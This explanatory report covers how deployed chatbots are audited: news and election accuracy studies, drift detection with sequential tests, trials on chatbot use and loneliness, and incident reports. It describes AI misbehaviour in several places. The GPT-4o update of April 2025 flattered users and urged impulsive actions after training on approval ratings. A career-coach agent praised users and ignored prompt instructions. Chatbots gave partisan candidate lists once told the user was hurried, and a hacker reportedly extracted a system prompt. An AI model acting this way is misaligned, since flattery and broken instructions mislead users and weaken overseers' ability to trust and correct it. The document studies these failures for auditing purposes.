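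From a long list of popular searches, the EBU and BBC picked the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something a chatbot could use, without considering difficulty. Leaving aside problems with sources, journalists found significant faults in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list of questions like the first would have produced a headline rate about five times as high as a list like the second. As in the shopping audit, the rate does not measure the prevalence of faults, even though the questions came from real people.

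A chatbot's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's news over 14 days in February 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, many of the chatbots answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but accuracy dropped sharply when the premise of a question was slightly wrong. The chatbots were newer, which may explain some of the difference between these scores and the 45% of answers in which journalists found significant problems. But a multiple-choice question also shows the chatbot the right answer, and it cannot reveal a missing source or a misleading summary.

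### How the definition of a fault sets the rate

A combined failure rate can only rise as the auditor adds criteria. Forum AI counted an election answer as flawed if it had a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a news outlet controlled by a foreign state. By this measure, 90% of the answers were flawed. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% contained a factual error. At least 54% of the answers therefore failed only on bias or sources.

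The definition can also change which chatbot looks worst. In the EBU and BBC study, 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots. Almost all of the gap came from problems with sources, which the journalists found to be significant in 72% of Gemini's answers. Gemini did best on general factual accuracy, with significant errors in 14% of its answers according to the published counts, while ChatGPT did worst, with 20%.

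The broadcasters also began each question by asking the chatbot to use their material where possible, which few members of the public would do. This showed how chatbots treat their journalism, but it may have caused some of the sourcing failures. The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result. Because the chatbots' names were hidden, any general dislike of chatbots could still have affected the overall rate, but not the comparison between products.

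Forum AI's figures depend on its AI judges, which agree with experts 86% of the time and so could make many mistakes. But the judges found factual errors in only about 9% of ChatGPT's answers. If they are more likely to flag a wrong answer than an accurate one, they wrongly flagged at most about 9% of ChatGPT's accurate answers. False alarms at that rate could not alone explain the 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok, although the judges might make more mistakes on some chatbots' answers than on others'.

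Even an accurate answer can fail to connect a voter with authoritative election information. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that, in a test, ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with such information less than half the time.

### What providers dispute

In the IFPG study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one in three answers on voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. One of Claude's answers gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on it could have lost the chance to vote. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had partly used the API. IFPG said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar.

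Meta raised this objection in 2024 after researchers reported that AI models got election questions wrong more than half the time. It pointed out that the researchers had tested Llama 2, a model for developers. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, the company said that most answers from its consumer product, Meta AI, directed users to sources of official information.

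The objection is reasonable in principle, but it is a weak explanation for an error rate of one in three. In the large comparison by Wang and colleagues, Claude models were slightly more accurate through the API than in the app. Anthropic could settle the objection by running IFPG's questions through its own app and publishing the answers.

NPR also ran a small test, posing as three New York voters with different politics. Five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but after NPR told them the user was in a hurry, four produced lists to suit the liberal and the conservative voter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said people had asked whom or what to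 vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude between 21 and 27 September.

Outside auditors can't produce a figure like Anthropic's. But the sampled week ended more than a month before the election, and such requests probably became more common as polling day approached. The figure also does not cover questions about deadlines and polling places, where the IFPG study found the most serious errors.

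### Results that outlive the product

One-off audits quickly go out of date. The EBU and BBC tested ChatGPT when its free version ran on GPT-4o, but OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, shortly before they published. The health audit appeared in April 2026, 14 months after the researchers asked their questions. People keep quoting the results after they are out of date. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still reporting the 45% figure alongside the EBU's demands for regulation.

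Repeating an audit can show whether chatbots have improved only if the rest of the test stays the same. The BBC had asked an earlier round of questions in December 2024. By the second round, the share of BBC-graded answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. But the questions were different, and the BBC used paid versions of three of the chatbots in the first round and free versions in the second. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further ahead, so the second round probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

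A rate can also rise because chatbots refuse less often. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims from the news. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), chatbots repeated them in 35% of cases in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The EBU and BBC note that the share of NewsGuard's questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. Among the questions they did answer, the false share still rose, from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, but this increase is only about half as large as the increase across all questions.

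### Full Fact's daily questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a planned series of reports, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. If Full Fact missed no days, each chatbot gave about 1,540 answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

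Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand against five criteria. *Factuality* means that the claims are accurate, *transparency* that the chatbot gives good sources and admits uncertainty, *timeliness* that the information is current, and *civic responsibility* that the answer is balanced and avoids spreading misinformation. *Consistency* means that the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. Testing consistency over time requires more than one round of questions.

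Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole of the UK where the rules differ between its four nations, which can be wrong for the person asking even if it is right for most readers. Scottish voters, for instance, must show photo ID at a UK general election but not at an election to the Scottish Parliament. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

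Because the questions stay the same, a change in their difficulty cannot explain a change in the results, as it might in the BBC's two rounds. Suzgun and colleagues instead wrote new questions each day. Their test better measures how chatbots handle fresh news, but if scores drop one day, that day's news may have been harder.

Even with fixed questions, the correct answer may change. If the government raises a benefit rate overnight, the auditor has to update the answer key that day. The information available on the web also changes. In October 2026, NewsGuard found that three AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated a baseless allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas. When the news agency AFP tried the tools later, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, they cited the fact-checkers. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* quotes Microsoft's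 explanation that little reliable information had been available at first. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore get better or worse without any change to its model.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Auditors call a change in a released system's behaviour over time "drift", whether or not the provider announces it. The best-known early study is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

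Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly. Chen and colleagues ran the output without removing the marks, so programs failed even if the code itself worked. Every number in the mathematics test was prime, so a model that switched from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "not prime" would go from an almost perfect score to almost zero without getting better or worse at mathematics. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, the drop was smaller, from 84% to 51%.

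The study did detect drift. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have seen that software break in June. But the headline figures measured changes in how GPT-4 tended to respond, and many readers took them as proof that it had become less intelligent. An auditor who finds a sudden change should read the answers from before and after it, since an automated grader can score a change in format as a sharp drop in quality.

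### Telling drift from chance

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong 10% of the time at random. If an auditor asks it once on Sunday and once on Monday, there is an 18% chance that one answer will be right and the other wrong. With 22 such questions, about four would change from one day to the next. An answer that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday is a problem for users whatever the cause, but it is not evidence that the system changed overnight.

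The timing of the errors is more informative than their number. If a chatbot is asked the same question once a day for 70 days and gets it wrong seven times, its error rate is 10%, whether the errors are scattered or all fall in the final week. If errors fell on random days, the chance of all seven falling in the final week would be about one in 1.2 billion, so an auditor who saw that pattern could be confident that something had changed.

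Asking each question several times a day, as the shopping audit did, shows how much random variation to expect between days. It also multiplies the number of answers to grade, which is a serious burden when people grade by hand. Human graders may also become stricter or more lenient over ten weeks. Mixing some old answers in with the new ones, with the dates removed, would reveal any such change.

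### Why checking every day produces false alarms

An ordinary statistical test is designed for a question that the auditor asks once. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 20 questions a day to find out whether its error rate has risen, and the true rate is 10%. The chatbot will give two wrong answers a day on average. It will give five or more by chance on only 4.3% of days, so five wrong answers would meet the usual 5% standard for a significant result.

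If the auditor applies this test every day for ten weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.043)⁷⁰ ≈ 95%

On average there will be three false alarms, and each could become a headline about a chatbot getting worse.

Pooling all the answers collected so far and testing the total each day reduces false alarms, but over 70 daily checks at the 5% standard, the chance of at least one is still roughly a third, and it keeps growing as long as the checks continue. The auditor could instead require much stronger evidence each day by dividing the 5% by the 70 planned tests. An alarm would then require eight wrong answers out of 20 in one day, which would happen only about once a month even if the error rate doubled to 20%.

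### A test that can run every day

Sequential tests let an auditor check the results as often as they like. The statistician Abraham Wald developed them in the 1940s for jobs such as inspecting wartime production, where stopping early saved money. A simple version keeps a running score that starts at 1. In the example, the auditor wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%. A wrong answer is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each one doubles the score (0.20 / 0.10). A right answer is slightly less likely, so each one multiplies the score by 8/9 (0.80 / 0.90). The auditor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

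Suppose the provider updates the chatbot after the third day and the error rate roughly doubles.

| Day | Wrong answers out of 20 | Day's multiplier | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.47 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| 7 | 5 | 5.47 | 8.69 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.43 | 21.11 |

The alarm comes on day 8. The ordinary daily test would have raised one on day 5, but it would almost certainly also have raised false alarms during any quiet ten-week period.

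The sequential test avoids this because, while the true error rate is 10%, each answer leaves the score unchanged on average:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, because otherwise the game would, on average, pay out more than it took in. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor checks every day for years.

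After a month of good results, the score in this version will be close to zero, and it may take weeks of bad answers to bring it back up. A common remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This weakens the guarantee, because a test that runs forever with these resets will eventually raise a false alarm. With the alarm set at 365 and one update a day, false alarms come at least a year apart on average. In the example, the score would have been 191 on day 8, and a ninth day with four wrong answers would have triggered the alarm.

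Both versions assume that errors occur independently. Some questions can be harder than others, as long as the average error rate is 10%. But if the chatbot's search tool fails for an afternoon, the chatbot may get ten questions wrong for one reason, and they will count as ten separate pieces of evidence. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which could be a new model, a rewritten system prompt, a change in search results or an outdated answer key. Outsiders often cannot tell, because providers can replace a model without changing its name, as apparently happened with GPT-5 in the API between August and October 2025.

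### Auditing as watching a limit

Vadlamani and colleagues propose organising all auditing of released systems in this way. They treat an audit as a statistical problem: monitoring whether a system violates a constraint when the evidence is uncertain. Someone first states a limit the system must stay within, such as a maximum rate of wrong answers about voting deadlines. The auditor then repeatedly estimates the risk that the system is exceeding it, allowing for noisy, late or missing evidence. If the risk becomes too high, the provider has to act, and the audit succeeds if the corrected system stays within the limit. Vadlamani and colleagues cite research on sequential testing as one basis for doing this rigorously. In the example above, the limit is an error rate of 10%, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

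The proposed limit on errors would catch problems that tracking change misses. A chatbot that has always given wrong deadlines in a third of its answers shows no drift, but it would exceed any sensible limit on the first day. Tracking change can flag differences that need no correction, such as a new writing style. The proposal also requires auditors to state how sure they are, which the headline figures of one-off audits rarely include.

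Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that stating the limit is an unsolved problem. Fairness is the easiest case, because the law sometimes sets a number. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, it counts as a warning of discrimination if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. An auditor could apply the same rule to a chatbot. If the chatbot gave complete answers to 80% of questions in English and 60% of the same questions in Hindi, the ratio would be 75%, which is below the threshold. But the rule was written for hiring, and nobody has established that 80% is the right figure for answers about the news.

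Safety has no such number. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, much of the research assumes that people recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it, a principle that a monitor cannot apply. They expect usable limits to come from particular fields, such as health or finance, which already have their own standards. Even there, somebody has to decide which uses count as reasonable, because that determines whether a chatbot that fails only when people misuse it has broken its limit.

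The audits of 2025 and 2026 show how much a chatbot's result depends on how a rule defines a problematic answer. Suppose a regulator allowed at most a quarter of a chatbot's answers to a set of difficult health questions to be problematic. Taken together, the five chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit would have passed if the rule counted only highly problematic answers (19.6%), but failed if it also counted somewhat problematic ones (49.6% in total). The regulator could use statistics to check whether a chatbot is within a limit, but not to decide which of these two limits protects patients.

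Providers can also game a limit tied to a fixed list of questions. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers so that readers can check its judgments, but this also lets a provider patch those 22 answers alone, a risk that Casper and colleagues raise about known prompts. Keeping the list secret would prevent this, but outsiders could then no longer check the audit. An auditor could publish some questions and hold back others of the same kind. If the chatbot then improved only on the published questions, the provider had probably patched those answers specifically.

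## Trials and panels that follow what happens to users

A transcript can show that a chatbot flattered a lonely user for an hour, but not whether that user was lonelier a month later. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people about their lives more than once. In a panel study, they record how much people use chatbots and how those people fare. In a trial, they also randomly assign who uses a chatbot or which kind they use.

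### Why heavy use and loneliness can go together

Suppose a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than other people. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may turn to chatbots. Moving to a new city could also cause both. Let Y₁ be a person's loneliness if they use a chatbot heavily, and Y₀ the same person's loneliness if they don't. The gap in the survey is then

(average Y₁ − average Y₀, both among heavy users) + (average Y₀ among heavy users − average Y₀ among others)

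The first bracket is the chatbot's effect on its heavy users, and the second is how much lonelier those people would have been anyway. A bigger survey measures the sum more precisely but cannot separate the two. If researchers assign use at random, the two groups start out alike on average, so the second bracket is zero apart from chance.

A panel can show whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in loneliness. Dunigan Folk and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people once a quarter for a year, according to 404 Media. Loneliness predicted later chatbot use, and chatbot use predicted later loneliness. However, chatbot use did not predict a later decline in social connection, PsyPost reports. The researchers call their analyses exploratory, and something that happens between two surveys could still affect both loneliness and chatbot use.

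### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

The trial published alongside EmoClassifiersV1 recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Phang and colleagues gave participants ChatGPT accounts, asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid them $100 for completing the study. They randomly assigned each person to text, an engaging voice or a more distant, professional voice. They also randomly assigned each person to daily personal topics (such as a treasured memory), practical topics (such as budgeting) or no set topic. This gave nine conditions with about 109 people in each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

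In the first analysis, from March 2025, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text for the same length of time. But participants chose how long to talk after being assigned a condition. If an engaging voice kept mildly curious people talking for 20 minutes, while only the loneliest people typed for that long, a comparison at equal times would compare different kinds of people. Adjusting for time can therefore undo the benefit of random assignment. Fang, Liu and colleagues revised the analysis that October in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) and found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

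The heaviest ChatGPT users had worse outcomes: by the end, they socialised less and had become more dependent on the chatbot. Although this finding comes from a trial, it is observational, because participants chose their extra hours themselves. The correlation between total time and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation between people in that change. People who socialised less at the start also later used ChatGPT slightly more.

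On average, participants finished the month less lonely but socialising less. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change, because it had no comparison group without a chatbot. People who join a study in an unusually lonely week tend to feel less lonely four weeks later whatever they do. Phang and colleagues list the lack of such a group among the things they would change.

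### Trials with a comparison group

Three trials published in 2026 had a more useful comparison. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026). In a University of British Columbia trial, students texted a chatbot, texted another student, or kept a journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026).

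| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 28 days | Usual habits, including any AI use | Rose with daily AI conversations |
| UBC News | About 300 first-year students | 2 weeks | Texting a randomly chosen student, or keeping a journal | Fell about 9% with a student, 2% with the chatbot or journal |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 active ChatGPT users | 14 days without AI | 1 day without AI | Fell with 14 days without AI |

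The percentages for the students come from the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*.

The French participants who talked to AI also became less satisfied with life, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Yet they found the conversations pleasant, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Shorter studies may have been more favourable because a conversation can lift someone's mood that evening even if it replaces a phone call to a friend. Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which people felt less lonely after one 15-minute chat with an empathetic chatbot, and again when they repeated the chats daily for a week.

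The trial's analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, proposed that AI conversations could do harm by replacing time with other people or by encouraging people to dwell on their problems. The increase in dinners eaten alone fits the first explanation. Dwelling on problems might have little to do with AI, since a daily instruction to discuss personal matters could make people brood whoever was listening. A journaling group in France would have helped test whether the instruction itself had this effect. The students who kept a journal did not become lonelier, which is weak evidence that it did not.

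Fréget and colleagues compared everyone they had asked to talk to AI with those they had not asked, whether or not people complied. This keeps the groups comparable, but it measures the effect of being asked, including on people who would never have chosen such conversations. The researchers did not see any conversations and relied on participants to report how often they had them.

In the deactivation trial, 84.4% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use of AI. During the two weeks without it, participants met more people in person and asked others for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness was statistically significant (p = 0.03) and was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI (p = 0.02), though neither p-value is far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial measured the effects of stopping regular use, which may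 not be the opposite of the effects of starting.

Participants in all three trials knew what they had been assigned to do and reported their own loneliness. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. Such expectations are less likely to bias counts of dinners eaten alone or people met than answers on a loneliness scale, but the counts still depend on participants' memory and honesty.

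### A career coach checked against its own instructions

Random assignment can show that a chatbot changed an outcome, but not which part of its behaviour did so. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) looked for the cause in the transcripts of an earlier trial. Participants had spent four days on career exercises, either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a survey form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, those who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful.

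Nepal and colleagues audited the agent by comparing its behaviour with the instructions in its system prompt. They marked each of its messages for nine kinds of move, most taken from research on counselling. For example, to check whether the agent followed an instruction to ask "gently challenging" questions, they counted the messages in which it raised a doubt that the participant had not. Two people coded the same 200 messages, half from the agent and half from participants. Language models whose labels agreed well enough with theirs then labelled all 17,930 messages. The smaller study, with students, used a different prompt, so the audit covers two sets of instructions.

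| Instruction | Study | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Larger | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Use the scripted ending | Larger | Complied in 98% of sessions |
| Do not automatically validate what the user says | Larger | Praised or reassured in 52% of messages |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Larger | Raised a challenge in 1.2% of messages |
| Ask one question at a time | Student | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of messages |
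| Get at least 15 responses per session | Student | Complied in 7% of sessions |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that are easy to check, but in the last two rows it broke some of those as well. The firmer warning against praise may also have had some effect, since praise was much more common in the student study (84% of messages), where the wording was milder, though the participants differed too. The result on challenges is clearer, because the students' prompt didn't include an instruction to raise them and the agent did so at almost the same rate, 1.1%. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but they agreed that challenges were rare.

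Participants generally did not do better when the agent followed its prompt more closely. Nepal and colleagues ran 48 tests of whether a day's conversation predicted how the participant felt that evening, and found no reliable link. They ran another 32 tests comparing people's conversations over the four days with their state at the end, and only one link held up after correction for the number of tests. Among 107 participants, those whom the agent asked to make a decision more often ended with more doubt about their careers. An increase of one standard deviation in these requests went with an increase of 0.25 standard deviations in doubt. The agent was following its instructions when it made these requests, because the exercises required it to get a decision.

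Chance is an unlikely explanation (adjusted p < 0.001), but the requests may not have caused the doubt. The trial randomly assigned people to the agent or the form, not to a number of requests. When someone hesitated, the agent usually asked again, so indecisive people received more requests and might have ended up more doubtful anyway. The researchers adjusted for doubt at the start, but this removes only part of the problem. Before looking at the data, they had also predicted that people who received more requests would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice. Neither result was statistically significant. A new trial could test whether the requests cause doubt by randomly assigning some people to an agent that accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer.

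The data are less informative about the instructions that the agent ignored. More than half of the participants never received a challenge and all of them received some praise, so nobody knows how people would have fared with an agent that followed those instructions.

### Four weeks with the same chatbot

An audit can also follow how a chatbot treats the same people over time. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed weekly conversations between 110 people and a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. They also used 145 transcripts donated by users of the AI companion services Character.AI and Replika.

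A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress about an outside event, inner distress or a request for help. It sorted each reply into one of seven types, such as practical advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. The researchers wanted to estimate each chatbot's response policy, which is the probability of each type of reply when the user is in a given state. A simple way to estimate this would be to count replies. If a chatbot answers 30 of 100 distressed messages with a follow-up question, the probability is about 30%.

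Chu and colleagues instead used inverse reinforcement learning, which also takes into account what users tend to write next. It treats the chatbot as if it were choosing replies to earn rewards, and works out which rewards would best explain its behaviour. In the standard form of their method, the probability of reply a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the reward for that reply plus the rewards likely to follow it, and the sum covers every possible reply b. The rewards summarise how the chatbot behaves. They do not reveal what its developer trained it to do.

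GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice, while Replika asked questions and expressed warmth. Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, probably because its users create many different characters. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to respond with practical support. But the GPT-4.1 users were in a controlled study, while the others chose which conversations to donate. Chu and colleagues therefore treat these as differences between datasets, not between the products alone.

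The change over time is more informative because it comes from repeated conversations with the same chatbot. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions. When users expressed inner distress, it also increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere instead of questioning what they said. For example, if a chatbot asked a follow-up question after 40% of distressed messages in the first week, then 30%, 20% and 10% in the next three, an audit of the first week would find a rate of 40%. The average over the month would be 25% if each week had the same number of such messages. Neither figure would show that the rate had fallen to 10% by the fourth week.

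The decline in questions is fairly well measured, since the labelling model found about 80% of them and about 80% of those it labelled were correct. It missed about two thirds of the replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred users elsewhere, so the evidence on those is weaker. The decline may be harmless, because a chatbot that remembers three earlier sessions has less need to ask about someone's family or job. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot without memory. Its research questions concern the replies, not how users fared afterwards.

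Chu and colleagues call their comparisons between groups of users exploratory. GPT-4.1 appeared to ask fewer questions of people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Replika appeared to give more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. The Replika data come from only 45 people, so each group is very small.

### Small effects, rare harms and old models

A trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. The French trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people completed it, according to its registry entry. By the same calculation, a comparison of two of the three ChatGPT versions in the OpenAI and MIT trial, with about 327 people each, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.22. That trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.06.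 But a significant result in a trial as large as the French one may reflect a change too small for most people to notice.

Even the French trial was too small to study the most serious harms. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, a sample of 981 would include fewer than one such person, and a sample of 12,365 would include about nine, split between two groups. Transcripts from people who report harm contain many more of these cases but lack a comparison group. Four weeks may also be too short for dependence or a delusion to develop. The year-long panel covers more time but did not randomly assign participants.

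The models also change faster than researchers can publish. The students' chatbot and the career agent both ran on GPT-4o. The larger career study took place in October and November 2025, when OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT's free version to GPT-5, and the audit is due to appear in 2027. The audit's figures for praise and challenges describe a model that most users had stopped using. The French trial, which ran in early 2026, let people choose their own tools, so its result reflects a mix of products. A finding that AI replaces time with friends may still hold for later models, because it depends partly on people's habits. Researchers would have to repeat the audit to find out whether a newer model praises less or challenges more, and Nepal and colleagues have shared their coding scheme so that others can.

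## Incident reports, complaints and inquiries after a failure

Audits and trials address questions chosen in advance, but many failures come to light less systematically. Users complain to the provider or post screenshots, a researcher finds a flaw by chance, or a family reads a dead relative's conversations and goes to court. Such reports can prove that a failure happened and sometimes explain how, but the number of reports doesn't show how common the failure is.

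### From a count to a rate

One well-documented case refutes a claim that a chatbot never does something. It can also reveal a fault that no test covered. To get from cases to a rate, let N be the number of conversations, p the share in which the fault occurs and q the share of those failures that somebody reports. Then

number of reports = N × p × q

Suppose chatbot A has 100 million conversations a week and fails in 0.01% of them. If users report one failure in 1,000, that produces 10 reports a week. Chatbot B has 10 million conversations a week and fails in 0.1% of them, but its users report only one failure in 5,000, which produces two. B's failure rate is ten times A's, but B gets a fifth as many reports. A provider knows how many conversations its chatbot has, but usually nobody knows what share of failures users report.

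The share of failures that people report changes over time, for instance when a news story prompts them to look through their old chats. It also depends on the type of failure. A user who gets a wrong train time finds out at the station, but a user whom a chatbot flatters may be pleased and see no reason to complain.

Several reports can also come from one source. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that it had made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated the suits, used the same counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages. Anyone counting complaints should not treat these as eight independent findings.

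| Route | What it can show | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback to the provider | Which replies users dislike, soon after release | Faults that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Public posts | That a fault reaches ordinary users | The rest of the conversation and the user's settings |
| Incident database | Which accounts concern the same event | Events that nobody publicised |
| Researcher's flaw report | How to reproduce the fault | How often ordinary users run into it |
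| Court case | Whole conversations and possibly internal records | Similar users who came to no harm |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to the second, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

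The update had done well in most of the checks before release. It generally looked good on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that agreed too readily with well-meaning ones. The small number of users who then got the new model in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it, judging by how their ratings, preferences and usage compared with those of other users.

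That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the A/B test counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on such ratings. A model trained to get approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. OpenAI thinks the new signal probably favoured agreeable answers, and that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

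OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, came closest to catching the problem. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of favourable numbers despite the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

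OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company did not measure it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was fully in place for roughly two days before the first repair and was gone about four days after the rollout finished. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

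VentureBeat (2025) attributes the withdrawal of the update to widespread reports that ChatGPT was too flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's accounts mention both user feedback and internal signals but do not separate the two, so it isn't clear whether the company would have acted as quickly without the public complaints. Neither account gives the share of replies that were sycophantic. The episode is good evidence that the update made ChatGPT worse in a way people noticed, but it gives little indication of how many people were affected.

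Outsiders also tried to find the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt. According to Fortune, he compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback and identified changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night as an emergency repair, so some of the differences he found may have come from that repair. Comparing prompts also cannot identify the changes in training that OpenAI blames for the flattery.

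The company's explanation also changed. On 29 April it said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It disclosed the testers' warning and the missing sycophancy test only in its second account. Both admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe, but outsiders could not have discovered either by testing the chatbot.

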